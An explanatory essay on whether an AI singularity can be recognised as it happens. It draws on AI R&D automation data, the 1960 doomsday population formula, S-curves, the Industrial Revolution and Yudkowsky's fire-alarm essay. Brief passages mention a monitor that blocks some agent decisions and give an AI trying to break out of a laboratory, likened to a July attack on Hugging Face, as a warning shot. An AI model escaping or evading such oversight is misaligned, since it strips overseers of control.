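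A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since duplicated work should keep it at or below 1. Growing computing power may have inflated the estimates, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If λ were 1 and the ratio λ/β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The assumption that nothing else slows the process matters more. They admit that they have no direct data on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow it, or on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

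### What AI researchers said

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed. Twenty researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

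Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. This may be because people inside the companies have seen earlier objections fail, or because people who already expect automated research choose to work there. Some interviewees also pointed out that companies want to impress investors, and others said that academics risk their reputations by discussing an intelligence explosion.

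The two groups agreed more about what would be hard for AI. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected deciding to be harder. Two thought the difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad, since AI can already generate plenty. Kirgis and colleagues' two cases, where the engineering was done but the authors rejected the findings, are consistent with this.

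Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change interviewees' minds. One interviewee would look for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain a year later, but in an informal poll, so whether AI has reached this milestone depends on how one measures the gain. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them to themselves. METR's finding that the acceleration is clearest in unreleased models supports that expectation.

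The researchers invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. Those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. The study is therefore a better guide to the arguments than to how many AI researchers accept them.

### What laboratories could measure and disclose

Anthropic has proposed that other AI companies regularly publish figures like its own. Besides the automation index, it disclosed that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, and that a monitoring system blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. These figures help outsiders judge how closely people supervise the agents, but they don't show how much faster research is going.

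Cunningham and colleagues ask for data to fill the gaps in their calculation. They want companies to publish how much computing power they used to train models after 2024, which would help show how fast software efficiency is growing. They also want to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. That share would be more informative than the share of code written by AI, because it counts discoveries rather than the code written to make them.

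Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to send standardised reports to public authorities and outside auditors. The reports would cover what is slowing research down, how much of it AI does, how fast software efficiency is improving, and how people supervise AI systems in important research decisions. Independent reviewers could also work inside the companies. Confidential reporting would answer part of McCandlish's objection, because a regulator could see what was driving the acceleration without telling Anthropic's competitors. The public would still have to trust the regulator, as it now has to trust METR.

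Some of the most useful evidence would require experiments like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed. Cunningham and colleagues would randomly vary both the labour and the computing power each research team gets. Because this is expensive, they also propose asking managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

They would also like a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to productivity. A company could run one by giving half its teams a new model a month before the rest. Unlike the surveys and trend lines, the trial would have a comparison group that did the same work in the same month without the new model. It would still miss some company-wide effects, because faster teams might compete for the same chips, and their discoveries would help the teams that were waiting.

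## Why present trends do not settle the long run

Even an exact measurement of how fast AI research is moving today would not show how long it will keep that pace. Forecasters have had the same problem with other growth curves, and the date predicted in one of their best-known forecasts passed in November 2026. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the world's population would become infinite on about that date if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

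### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time the number of years left halves. The formula gives a doubling time of about 1,000 years at the start of the period, 34 years in 1960 and three and a half years in 2020. Successive doubling times have a finite sum, so the formula's population becomes infinite on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. The formula corresponds to an r of about 2 in the growth equation that researchers now use for AI.

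The three had a reason to expect such a curve. Animals that compete for food usually multiply more slowly as they become crowded, but people can communicate and so cooperate against hunger, disease and other dangers. If a larger population does this better, growth should speed up as numbers rise. The formula typically missed the historical estimates by only about 7%, and the three gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years. They added that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

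The table compares the formula's predictions with actual populations. The actual populations are based on the United Nations figures in Population Review's *World Population* (2026), which give the year the population reached each new billion, so the values for 2000 and 2020 are interpolated.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
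| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | About 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2011 | 11.6 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | About 7.8 billion | 14% |

For three decades, the formula erred mainly by being too low. It still did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). *Footprints to singularity* (Bystroff, 2021) says it stayed within 8% of the true population for 40 years. That overstates its accuracy a little, since the published formula was 12% too low in 1974 and 13% too high in 2000, but few forecasts do as well for so long.

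People who checked the formula against the population count had good reason to be impressed. Umpleby's list of follow-up papers, *Papers on World Population*, includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms notes that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. It fell behind at about that time and never caught up.

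But the growth rate had begun to fall thirty years earlier. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, puts the peak in 1963, at just over 2% a year, and the rate in 2020 at under 1%. The formula requires a rate that keeps rising. Umpleby was right when he reported in 1987 that the population was ahead of the formula's prediction, although growth had been slowing for 24 years. The unusually fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s had put the population so far ahead that the prediction took decades to overtake it.

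That fast growth and the slowdown after it had related causes. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, describe how better medicine and sanitation cut death rates in the middle of the century while birth rates stayed about the same. Birth rates then began a long fall because parents no longer needed many births to be sure that some children would survive, and new contraceptives gave women more control. More women also had jobs, and education became more important for getting one, which encouraged people to have children later. The formula includes none of these factors, only the date and three fitted numbers.

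Von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to a real problem, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), and did not literally expect an infinite population. His paper argued that society needed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, which would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. The world's birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, without any single mechanism to control it.

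The demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his colleagues had taken the paper for a joke, according to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*. The three replied that he might ask a physicist to help him with the equations. Other critics said that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen was milder in 2026, saying that the formula had matched reality until demographic conditions changed, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*.

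The margin of error of five and a half years did not account for the possibility of that change. It measured only how precisely the old data fixed the date if the formula continued to apply. Most margins of error on AI trends also leave out the chance that the trend will stop holding.

### Steep ahead and flat behind

Many people who say that the singularity is here point to how fast technology is advancing compared with the past. On an exponential curve, this comparison gives the same result on every date. Suppose something doubles every year and today's amount is 1. Ten years ago it was about 0.001, and in ten years it will be 1,024. On a chart scaled to fit both, the past looks flat and the future looks nearly vertical. If the chart is redrawn in ten years, after the amount has grown a thousandfold, it will have exactly the same shape.

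In his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against Kurzweil that if a singularity seems close from every point on the curve, people can't use that feeling to work out where on the curve they are. Seth, who made the same point about Altman and Musk, also told Live Science that people could identify a singularity only in hindsight. But on an exact exponential, people could not identify one even in hindsight, because no date on the curve stands out from the others.

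The usual remedy is a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. *Hyper-exponential growth in an epidemic model* (Halley, 2026) explains that exponential growth is a straight line on this scale, while growth whose rate keeps rising still bends upward. World population bends upward for most of its history. Lehman and colleagues enlarged the part of the population chart that seems flat and found that it also curves upward, after an apparently flat stretch of its own.

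So Kelly's argument removes one bad reason to believe in a singularity, but it does not show that the belief is false. The doomsday formula did have a special date, and a logarithmic chart drawn in 1960 would have shown the bend, which was real but did not continue.

### S-curves

Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-curve. It is almost exponential at first, slows down about halfway to the limit and then levels off. In the standard version, called logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit the quantity has reached.

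The next table follows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year. One has no limit, one has a limit of 1,000, and one has a limit of a million.

| Year | No limit | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,080 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,700 |

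After five years, the curve with the lower limit is only 3% below the exponential. Someone whose measurements were off by 10% could not tell the three curves apart. By year eight the gap is 20%, which is easier to see, but the quantity has already reached a fifth of its limit. The curve with a limit of a million still looks exponential in year twelve.

An approaching limit shows up in the growth rate before it shows up in the level, as it did with population. With the limit of 1,000, the quantity grows by 94% between years five and six, by 89% the next year and by 80% the year after that. Detecting this decline requires measuring the growth rate to within a few percentage points. Even then, the decline could be a temporary setback rather than the approach to a limit.

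People who expected population to follow an S-curve have not forecast it any better than von Foerster did. Lehman and colleagues recount that the biologist Raymond Pearl, writing about thirty years before von Foerster, assumed that world population must be approaching a ceiling, although its percentage growth rate was still rising. Pearl and others proposed one ceiling after another, and the population passed each one.

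Bystroff also fitted a model to past population figures, but his was more elaborate and included damage to the natural world that lowers the number of people it can feed. He ran it a million times with randomly chosen settings and kept the 184 runs that came within about 50 million people of the actual figures for 1970 to 2010. From these he concluded in 2021 that the population might soon peak or might already have done so, but it kept growing and passed 8 billion shortly afterwards. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for July 2026 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. Bystroff's model fitted forty years of data very well, and the doomsday formula also fitted the data well for a while, yet they made opposite predictions, a crash and an infinite population.

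The limit can also move. Lehman and colleagues describe a model of Cohen's in which the number of people the Earth can support rises faster than the population. This looks like runaway growth, although a limit exists the whole time. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but similarly argues that a new one takes over when the old one slows down, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and that the sequence as a whole keeps accelerating.

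AI progress will almost certainly follow an S-curve in the end, since nothing physical grows forever, but this is little evidence for or against a singularity. AI could go through an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described before levelling off if the limit is far above human ability, but not if it is just above today's systems. Progress so far may look the same in both cases.

### Choosing the milestones

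Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration is a list of great events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, rather than a measurement of any single quantity. He plots how long each event came before the next. The gaps shrink from more than a billion years to decades, and on logarithmic axes the points fall close to a straight line that heads towards the present.

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis used thirteen such lists, which he had collected from a variety of scientific sources, and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the same events. He preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. In later articles he argued against Kurzweil that the acceleration depends on which events people choose to count.

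The gaps between milestones are meaningful only if the milestones are about equally important, but people remember recent events in more detail and may therefore include less important ones. Suppose a historian with no theory of acceleration lists one event each from about 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, because the more recent past seems richer to her. The gaps of 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years shrink towards the day she wrote the list. A historian with the same habit in 1500 would have produced the same pattern, with the gaps shrinking towards 1500.

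Kurzweil answered that he had used fifteen lists by different people and institutions, so no one person's taste could explain the result. Using many lists helps if the compilers' biases differ, but these compilers all lived at about the same time, so any tendency to favour the recent past would affect every list in the same direction. Comparing lists from different centuries would be a better check. If the milestones in an encyclopaedia from 1900 crowd together just before 1900, and those in a modern one thin out around 1900 and crowd together just before 2000, the crowding comes from the compilers.

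Modis's criticism also applies to his own curve, which he drew from the same kind of list. His preferred fit implied that the universe is about halfway through its life, but thirteen lists of memorable events are weak evidence for that. The recency problem is most severe when people count the AI breakthroughs of a single month, as Bauschard did in November 2026, because nobody has had time to forget the unimportant ones.

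### Choosing the window

Tracking a measured quantity avoids the problem of milestones, but someone still has to choose where the trend begins. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for the time horizon, the task length at which AI systems succeed half the time. METR calculated all three from the same data, changing only the starting date.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in that data. The table extends each trend from there to show what the horizon would be in November 2026 and when it would reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours.

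| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 | Reaches a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times | 18 hours | Autumn 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | February 2027 |

The long window contains the most models, so a single unusual release affects the result less. The short window leaves out systems from 2019 that could barely write a paragraph and may be a poor guide to the present. But anyone who picks the window after seeing the results can choose the one that gives the answer they want.

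The three figures could mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking, as a finite-time singularity would require. They could equally come from a single speed-up in about 2024, with steady exponential growth before and after. The longer windows would then give longer doubling times only because they mix the slow period with the fast one.

New measurements with METR's current tasks can't reliably decide between the forecasts in the table. Every forecast for November 2026 is above 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that because too few of its tasks are that long. In spring 2026, it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. A correction METR made in March matters much less. It fixed a fault in the method and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. At 89 days per doubling, there are about eight doublings in two years, and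 a 20% cut removes only a third of one, so the doubling time would rise to about 93 days.

Epoch's Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet, since Epoch can add harder benchmarks as AI systems master the old ones. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until the end of 2025. A later calculation, with data from September 2024 to September 2026, gives 14 points a year. The pace has therefore held steady since the 2024 increase, which favours a one-time change over a self-reinforcing acceleration, at least for the models that companies have released.

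METR's study of Anthropic used a similar index but found that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Both results can be right, because METR looked at one company and included models the public had not seen, while Epoch tracked the best public score from any company. That score can rise steadily even if one company is speeding up.

Researchers who study population have argued for much longer about which time window to fit. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* criticizes the usual method of picking an equation and fitting it over a "subjectively chosen time domain". It recommends transforming the data so that each equation would appear as a straight line, then using an equation only where the transformed data follow one. This test puts a change of regime in 1966, when there were about 3 billion people. *Global population*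 uses a similar test on the whole period since the last ice age and finds several earlier changes, including one at the fall of the Roman Empire.

This method is clearer about where a curve applies, but it finds a change only after enough later data have accumulated, so it doesn't help with the next one. Even when a single equation is fitted to a single period, the data may be consistent with very different dates for a singularity. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the doomsday formula and points out that a doomsday in about 2100, with a slightly higher exponent, also fits the history reasonably well. Moving the singularity by more than seventy years hardly changes the curve over the two thousand years before it. Ord described the same difficulty for AI, where local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

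### How soon a change of pace can show

Simple statistics show how long it takes to tell whether a trend has already changed, which is a separate question from whether it will last.

Imagine an economy that grows by 2% a year on average, with a typical variation of 2 points from one year to the next. Growth of 4% or of zero is then quite ordinary. Now the trend rises to 3% for good. A single year of 3% growth proves nothing, so an economist has to average several years. The typical error in an average of n years, called the standard error, is 2 points divided by the square root of n. By a common convention, a difference counts as real when it is at least two standard errors. The rise of 1 point meets this condition when

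1 = 2 × 2/√n

which gives an n of 16 years. If the trend jumps to 10% instead, growth in the very first year is likely to be about 8 points above the old average. That is four times the usual variation, so hardly anyone would put it down to chance.

The same test works for changes that arrive gradually:

| Change in the trend, starting from 2% a year | Years until it shows | Trend growth by then |
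|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 2.5% | 64 | 2.5% |
| Jumps to 3% | 16 | 3% |
| Jumps to 4% | 4 | 4% |
| Jumps to 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Rises by 0.1 points every year | 18 | 3.8% |
| Rises by a fifth of itself every year | 6 | 6% |

These times are optimistic. After 16 years, an economist would have only about an even chance of detecting the rise to 3%, because luck will leave the measured average below the threshold about half the time. A five-in-six chance would take 36 years. Both figures assume that she knows the old trend exactly. If she has to estimate it from 32 earlier years, she needs 32 years of data after the change just to have the even chance. With only 16 earlier years, no amount of later data is enough.

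American productivity growth has risen by about 0.7 percentage points since late 2019, which turned one of Nordhaus's tests weakly positive. If productivity growth typically varies by 1.5 points from year to year, it would take about 18 years of data to distinguish a rise that small from ordinary variation, and only seven years have passed.

Economists' record of recognizing real changes in productivity growth is consistent with this arithmetic. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), by Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams, compares what forecasters expected during the slowdown of the 1970s and the recovery of the 1990s with what later became clear. The forecasters changed their long-run estimates only gradually, much as a statistical rule would if it treated most of each surprise as temporary. Their caution was reasonable because most surprises are temporary.

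James Kahn and Robert Rich thought that economists could track the productivity trend better by also looking at other data. If households come to expect faster growth, for example, they may start spending more before the productivity figures are clear. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), they reported that a model that included such data could detect a change in the trend within a year or two. However, they built the model when the changes of the 1970s and 1990s were already well known, which made those changes easier to find. Its reading for 2006 was a harder test, and it indicated that the trend was still strong despite some recent weak figures. But in the averages that Syverson published ten years later, the slow period begins in 2005.

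The two studies give different estimates of how quickly a good method can work, and the failure in 2006 suggests that the slower estimate is more accurate for changes of about a point. Neither study is much of a guide to a change of 8 points, because no rich economy has had a lasting change that large.

An abrupt, very large transition would therefore be obvious almost at once, but nobody could see it in the figures beforehand. A small lasting rise would give people plenty of time to respond but may take a generation to confirm. Growth that accelerates quickly from a low start would give the most useful warning. In the last row of the table, the acceleration becomes detectable after six years, and growth passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year in year thirteen. That leaves seven years in which people could know that growth was accelerating before the economy reached a singularity.

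Even if observers established that AI progress was accelerating, they would not know whether the acceleration would continue. The world's population had grown faster and faster for most of recorded history, and there was far more data behind that trend than anyone has for AI, but the growth rate peaked in 1963.

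## Whether people living through a transition can recognise it

The Industrial Revolution is the best test of how well people can recognise a great change from what they see around them, as well as from statistics. It changed human life more than anything since the start of farming, and several founders of economics lived in Britain during its first decades. Yet the historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calls it "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". He writes that people in the 1790s knew France was having a revolution, but would have been astonished to hear that they were living through a more important one.

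### Growth of a third of a percent a year

In 1962, the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head began to climb steeply after 1785. Nicholas Crafts revised their figures in 1985 and found hardly any acceleration. He later worked on his estimates with Knick Harley, and they are often called the Crafts–Harley estimates. The table uses Crafts's growth rates as given in Wrigley (2003), *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*.

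| Period | Growth of output per head, per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1760–1780 | 0.01% | 6,900 years |
| 1780–1801 | 0.35% | 200 years |
| 1801–1831 | 0.52% | 130 years |

Deane and Cole's figures put the rise in output per head between 1760 and 1831 at 87%, but Crafts's imply less than 30%. By 2002, according to Wrigley, later research had, if anything, strengthened doubts that growth accelerated early.

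Total output grew faster, mostly because the population grew. In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley defines the Industrial Revolution by growth that doubles output every half-century or less. Britain almost met that standard between 1780 and 1801, when total output grew by 1.32% a year, a rate that would double it in 53 years. Yet the average person was hardly getting richer.

Nobody at the time had annual figures for national output, and even perfect ones would not have helped much. If growth in output per head typically varied by 2 percentage points from year to year, the usual statistical test would need about 360 years of data to distinguish annual growth of 0.52% from 0.31%.

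Historians did not settle the matter quickly in hindsight either. The standard figures had shown the acceleration for about twenty years before Crafts questioned it. His revision also moved much of the change earlier. Estimates of British output in the mid-nineteenth century have stayed about the same, so if growth before then was slower, Britain must have been richer at the start. Crafts's figures make its total output in 1760 about 60% larger than Deane and Cole had supposed. Much of Britain's lead over its neighbours had therefore opened up before the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution.

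### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo saw

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all recognised that economies could grow, and Smith thought growth could be brisk for a time and raise the wages of the poor. But Wrigley explains that all three were sure growth had to end, because production needed land and the supply of land was fixed. More people needed more food, more cloth needed more pasture for sheep, and more iron needed more wood for the furnaces. Farmers would have to use worse land or work the same land harder, profits would fall, and growth would stop.

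This was a good account of every economy up to then. It failed in Britain because coal supplied heat without taking up farmland or forest. Malthus published his version there in 1798, as it was ceasing to be true. Wrigley therefore thinks the most important question about the Industrial Revolution is why growth did not stop, rather than how it started.

The more obvious signs of progress would not have answered that question, because the Netherlands had shown them a century earlier:

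| | Netherlands | England |
|---|---|---|
| People living in towns of 5,000 or more | 24.7% in 1600, 33.9% in 1700 | 27.5% in 1800 |
| Workers in agriculture | About 40% in the 1670s | About 40% of men in 1800 |
| Farming | Output per worker roughly doubled in the 16th and 17th centuries | About as many farm workers in 1800 as in 1600, for more than twice the population |
| What happened next | The economy stagnated, and the urban share fell to 29.5% by 1800 | Growth continued |

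Adam Smith thought that Britain was following the Dutch, and Wrigley considers him right. Anyone in 1776 who wanted to know where Britain was heading could look to the Dutch, whose economy had stagnated. Single inventions would have been no better a guide. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor remark in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that if steam power had been enough to cause an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one.

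Coal would have been a better sign, because someone who worked out how much forest it would take to replace the coal Britain burned could have found the gap in the economists' argument. But to predict lasting growth, that person would also have had to know that no other limit was close. The historian Alan Macfarlane quotes Wrigley's judgement that it was reasonable until almost the middle of the nineteenth century to fear that England would share Holland's fate.

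People noticed the changes that affected them. The Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, knew that their trade was changing. But nobody working in a mill could see that the change would spread to the whole economy and continue for two centuries.

### Danto's chronicler

The philosopher Arthur Danto gave a more general reason why people cannot always know what has begun. He imagined a chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens and writes it all down. In 1618, the chronicler could record that rebels in Prague had thrown the emperor's officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could know it would last thirty years. Danto called statements like the second one narrative sentences. They describe an event by referring to later ones, so more information in 1618 would not have helped.

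"The singularity has begun" is a narrative sentence if the definition of a singularity includes what comes afterwards. Von Neumann's definition does, because it requires that human affairs stop continuing in any familiar form, and so does the economists', because it requires that growth rise and then stay high. Under either definition, no examination of the AI systems of 2026 could show that the sentence was true. Altman could still say truthfully that AI was improving fast, just as someone in 1618 could say that fighting had broken out. By contrast, whether Good's ultraintelligent machine exists depends only on what a machine can do now, so testers would not have to wait for later events.

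*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy paper, distinguishes Danto's problem from a similar one. In 1831, Charles Darwin spent hours examining rocks in a Welsh valley and saw no trace of the glacier that had shaped it. He was looking for fossils and missed the scratched rocks and boulders that he later called conspicuous. Darwin lacked the right idea to interpret facts that were already settled, whereas people in 1618 could not have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun because its length was still undecided.

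Two problems made the Industrial Revolution hard to recognise at the time. Britain already ran partly on coal in the 1790s, but people lacked the modern concept of energy, which physicists did not work out until the middle of the nineteenth century. It was also not yet settled whether growth would last. Both problems may apply to AI. Researchers may already have decisive evidence but not know how to interpret it. More research would help with that, but it would not tell them what people will decide to do in 2030.

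### When a present-tense claim can succeed

Under Danto's argument, people can still recognise some beginnings as they happen. A doctor who finds the influenza virus in a patient can say on the first day that influenza has begun. The claim is about an infection that is already there, so it stays true even if a drug stops the illness the next morning. Doctors also know from many earlier patients how influenza usually develops.

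No one has seen an earlier AI singularity, but people can sometimes recognise a new kind of event if they understand its mechanism. In December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi announced on the spot that his pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago had started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. He knew that splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split further atoms, and that the reaction would sustain itself if each split led on average to at least one more. His team measured the neutrons as they built the pile. When the count kept rising on its own, he could tell that the reaction was sustaining itself, and his claim that it had started remained true after he shut the pile down.

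For AI, the corresponding quantity is something like Burtsev's R, the reproduction number for AI research. If researchers could measure R reliably and found it well above 1, they could correctly say that self-amplifying improvement had begun. The 2026 measurements don't establish this. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but the company was also adding researchers and chips, which could have sped up progress without self-amplification, just as adding uranium can raise a neutron count before a chain reaction sustains itself.

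Even a good measurement of R would not show that a singularity had begun, because a process can sustain itself without exploding, as Fermi's chain reaction did. To know that AI was heading for an explosion, researchers would also need to know that R would stay above 1 well past human ability. That would require knowing how short each round of improvement could become, and whether tasks AI could not do would hold up the rest. If they knew all this, "a singularity is underway" could be justified as a statement about the present, as a diagnosis is.

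Danto used his argument against philosophers who claimed to know the plot of all of history, including the future. *Danto's Dialectic* explains that he thought such knowledge violated the conditions that make historical knowledge possible. Kurzweil's scheme, in which history moves through ever-shorter stages towards a singularity, is open to the same objection if its only support is the pattern of past stages. A forecast based on a measured mechanism would avoid this objection, because it would be a scientific prediction that could fail.

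### Has the singularity already happened?

People may already have lived through a singularity without recognising it. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) claims that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but he supports it with a checklist of changes. He says that technology grew exponentially and even geniuses failed to predict its course. Human life changed in a disorienting way, the old limits of space and time disappeared, and people merged with machines. Markets and bureaucracies, which he describes as vast, inhuman systems for processing information, also emerged and kept expanding. He does not consider these systems intelligent in the way people are.

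In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman describes modern states and corporations as the first singularity. He treats them as artificial agents that can outlive and overpower any individual. On this view, AI is the second time people have handed control to something they made.

How well these claims do depends on the definition:

| Definition | Industrial Revolution | States and corporations |
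|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | Met. In rich countries, a bad harvest no longer means hunger | Arguably met, over several centuries |
| Good | Not met. No machine surpassed people intellectually | Not met. They can do what no single person can, but people do their thinking |
| Vinge | Half met. Old models failed, but without any superhuman intelligence | Doubtful. He allowed for large networks that include people, but still put the event in the future |
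| Kurzweil | Not met. People used machines for muscle far more than for thought | Not met. They organise minds without extending them by machine |
| Economists | Met eventually, compared with growth under farming. Never close to Nordhaus's 20% a year | Not met by themselves, although they may have helped growth |
| Mathematicians | Not met. Growth did not go to infinity at any date | Not met |

Shalizi's best point is that the failed predictions of Malthus and Ricardo exactly fit Vinge's description of old models that people must discard. But those predictions failed because coal removed a physical limit, whereas Vinge had superhuman intelligence in mind. Shalizi's checklist is also imprecise about how long the change lasted. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's idea, divides the change into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010, which makes it almost a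 century longer than in Shalizi's account.

If Shalizi is right, the singularity happened at least a century before Altman announced it. That would show that von Neumann's definition is easy to meet, and that life can go on after a singularity of that kind, with people who understand the new world well enough to write its history. It would not rule out another great transformation in 2026.

### If everything sped up together

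In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If their computers became a thousand times faster and everything in the simulation sped up equally, the inhabitants would not notice, because their clocks and sunsets would speed up along with their thoughts. They could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would seem to slow down.

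People outside would notice the speed at first. They could record what the programs did and play it back slowly, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, partly because perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter therefore asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither those outside nor those inside experience one.

Hutter's example depends on everything speeding up at the same rate, which is not happening in 2026. People still think at the same speed, and children still take as long to grow up and clinical trials as long to run. The calendar therefore serves the same purpose as Hutter's window. If AI systems did a decade of research in a year, people could tell by comparing the results with the date.

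Two of Hutter's points still apply. Speed is not the same as intelligence, so a very fast AI laboratory might only be producing ordinary ideas quickly. And if extra computing power goes into more programs rather than faster ones, no single program would notice an explosion, even if the whole society of programs became much more capable. A researcher at an AI company with thousands of agents could similarly see only a small part of what they do. Outsiders might notice the physical effects more easily. If computers spread outwards, Hutter expects them to compete with people for resources, which people would notice even if they understood nothing the computers were doing.

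### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

A few people may recognise a transition long before a society does. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that no event will make it clear to everyone that artificial general intelligence is close. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, people do not want to look frightened, and a fire alarm works because everyone learns at once that it is acceptable to leave.

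Yudkowsky expects every sign of advanced AI to remain open to argument. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but mostly that chess was easier for computers than they had thought. Expert forecasts are not reliable warnings either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then flew two years later. In 1939, Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Yudkowsky also cites a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every task in 44 years, but every occupation only after 121. A reader of his essay compared the problem to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one, where the expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the one comes up.

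The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits Yudkowsky's prediction well. Few mathematical results would have seemed a better alarm beforehand, yet Musk and LeCun drew opposite conclusions about superintelligence when it came. Others could say that the problem was solved with two known techniques and a great deal of technical work, much as computers won at chess through fast search.

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes an alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face in July resembled that example, but people still disagreed about what it meant.

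Katja Grace (2021), who studies forecasts of AI, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thinks he misunderstands fire alarms. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and people who were with others still stayed in their seats. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. Grace thinks societies usually respond to danger without an alarm, as evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. In her view, social pressure makes this response slower than it should be but does not stop it.

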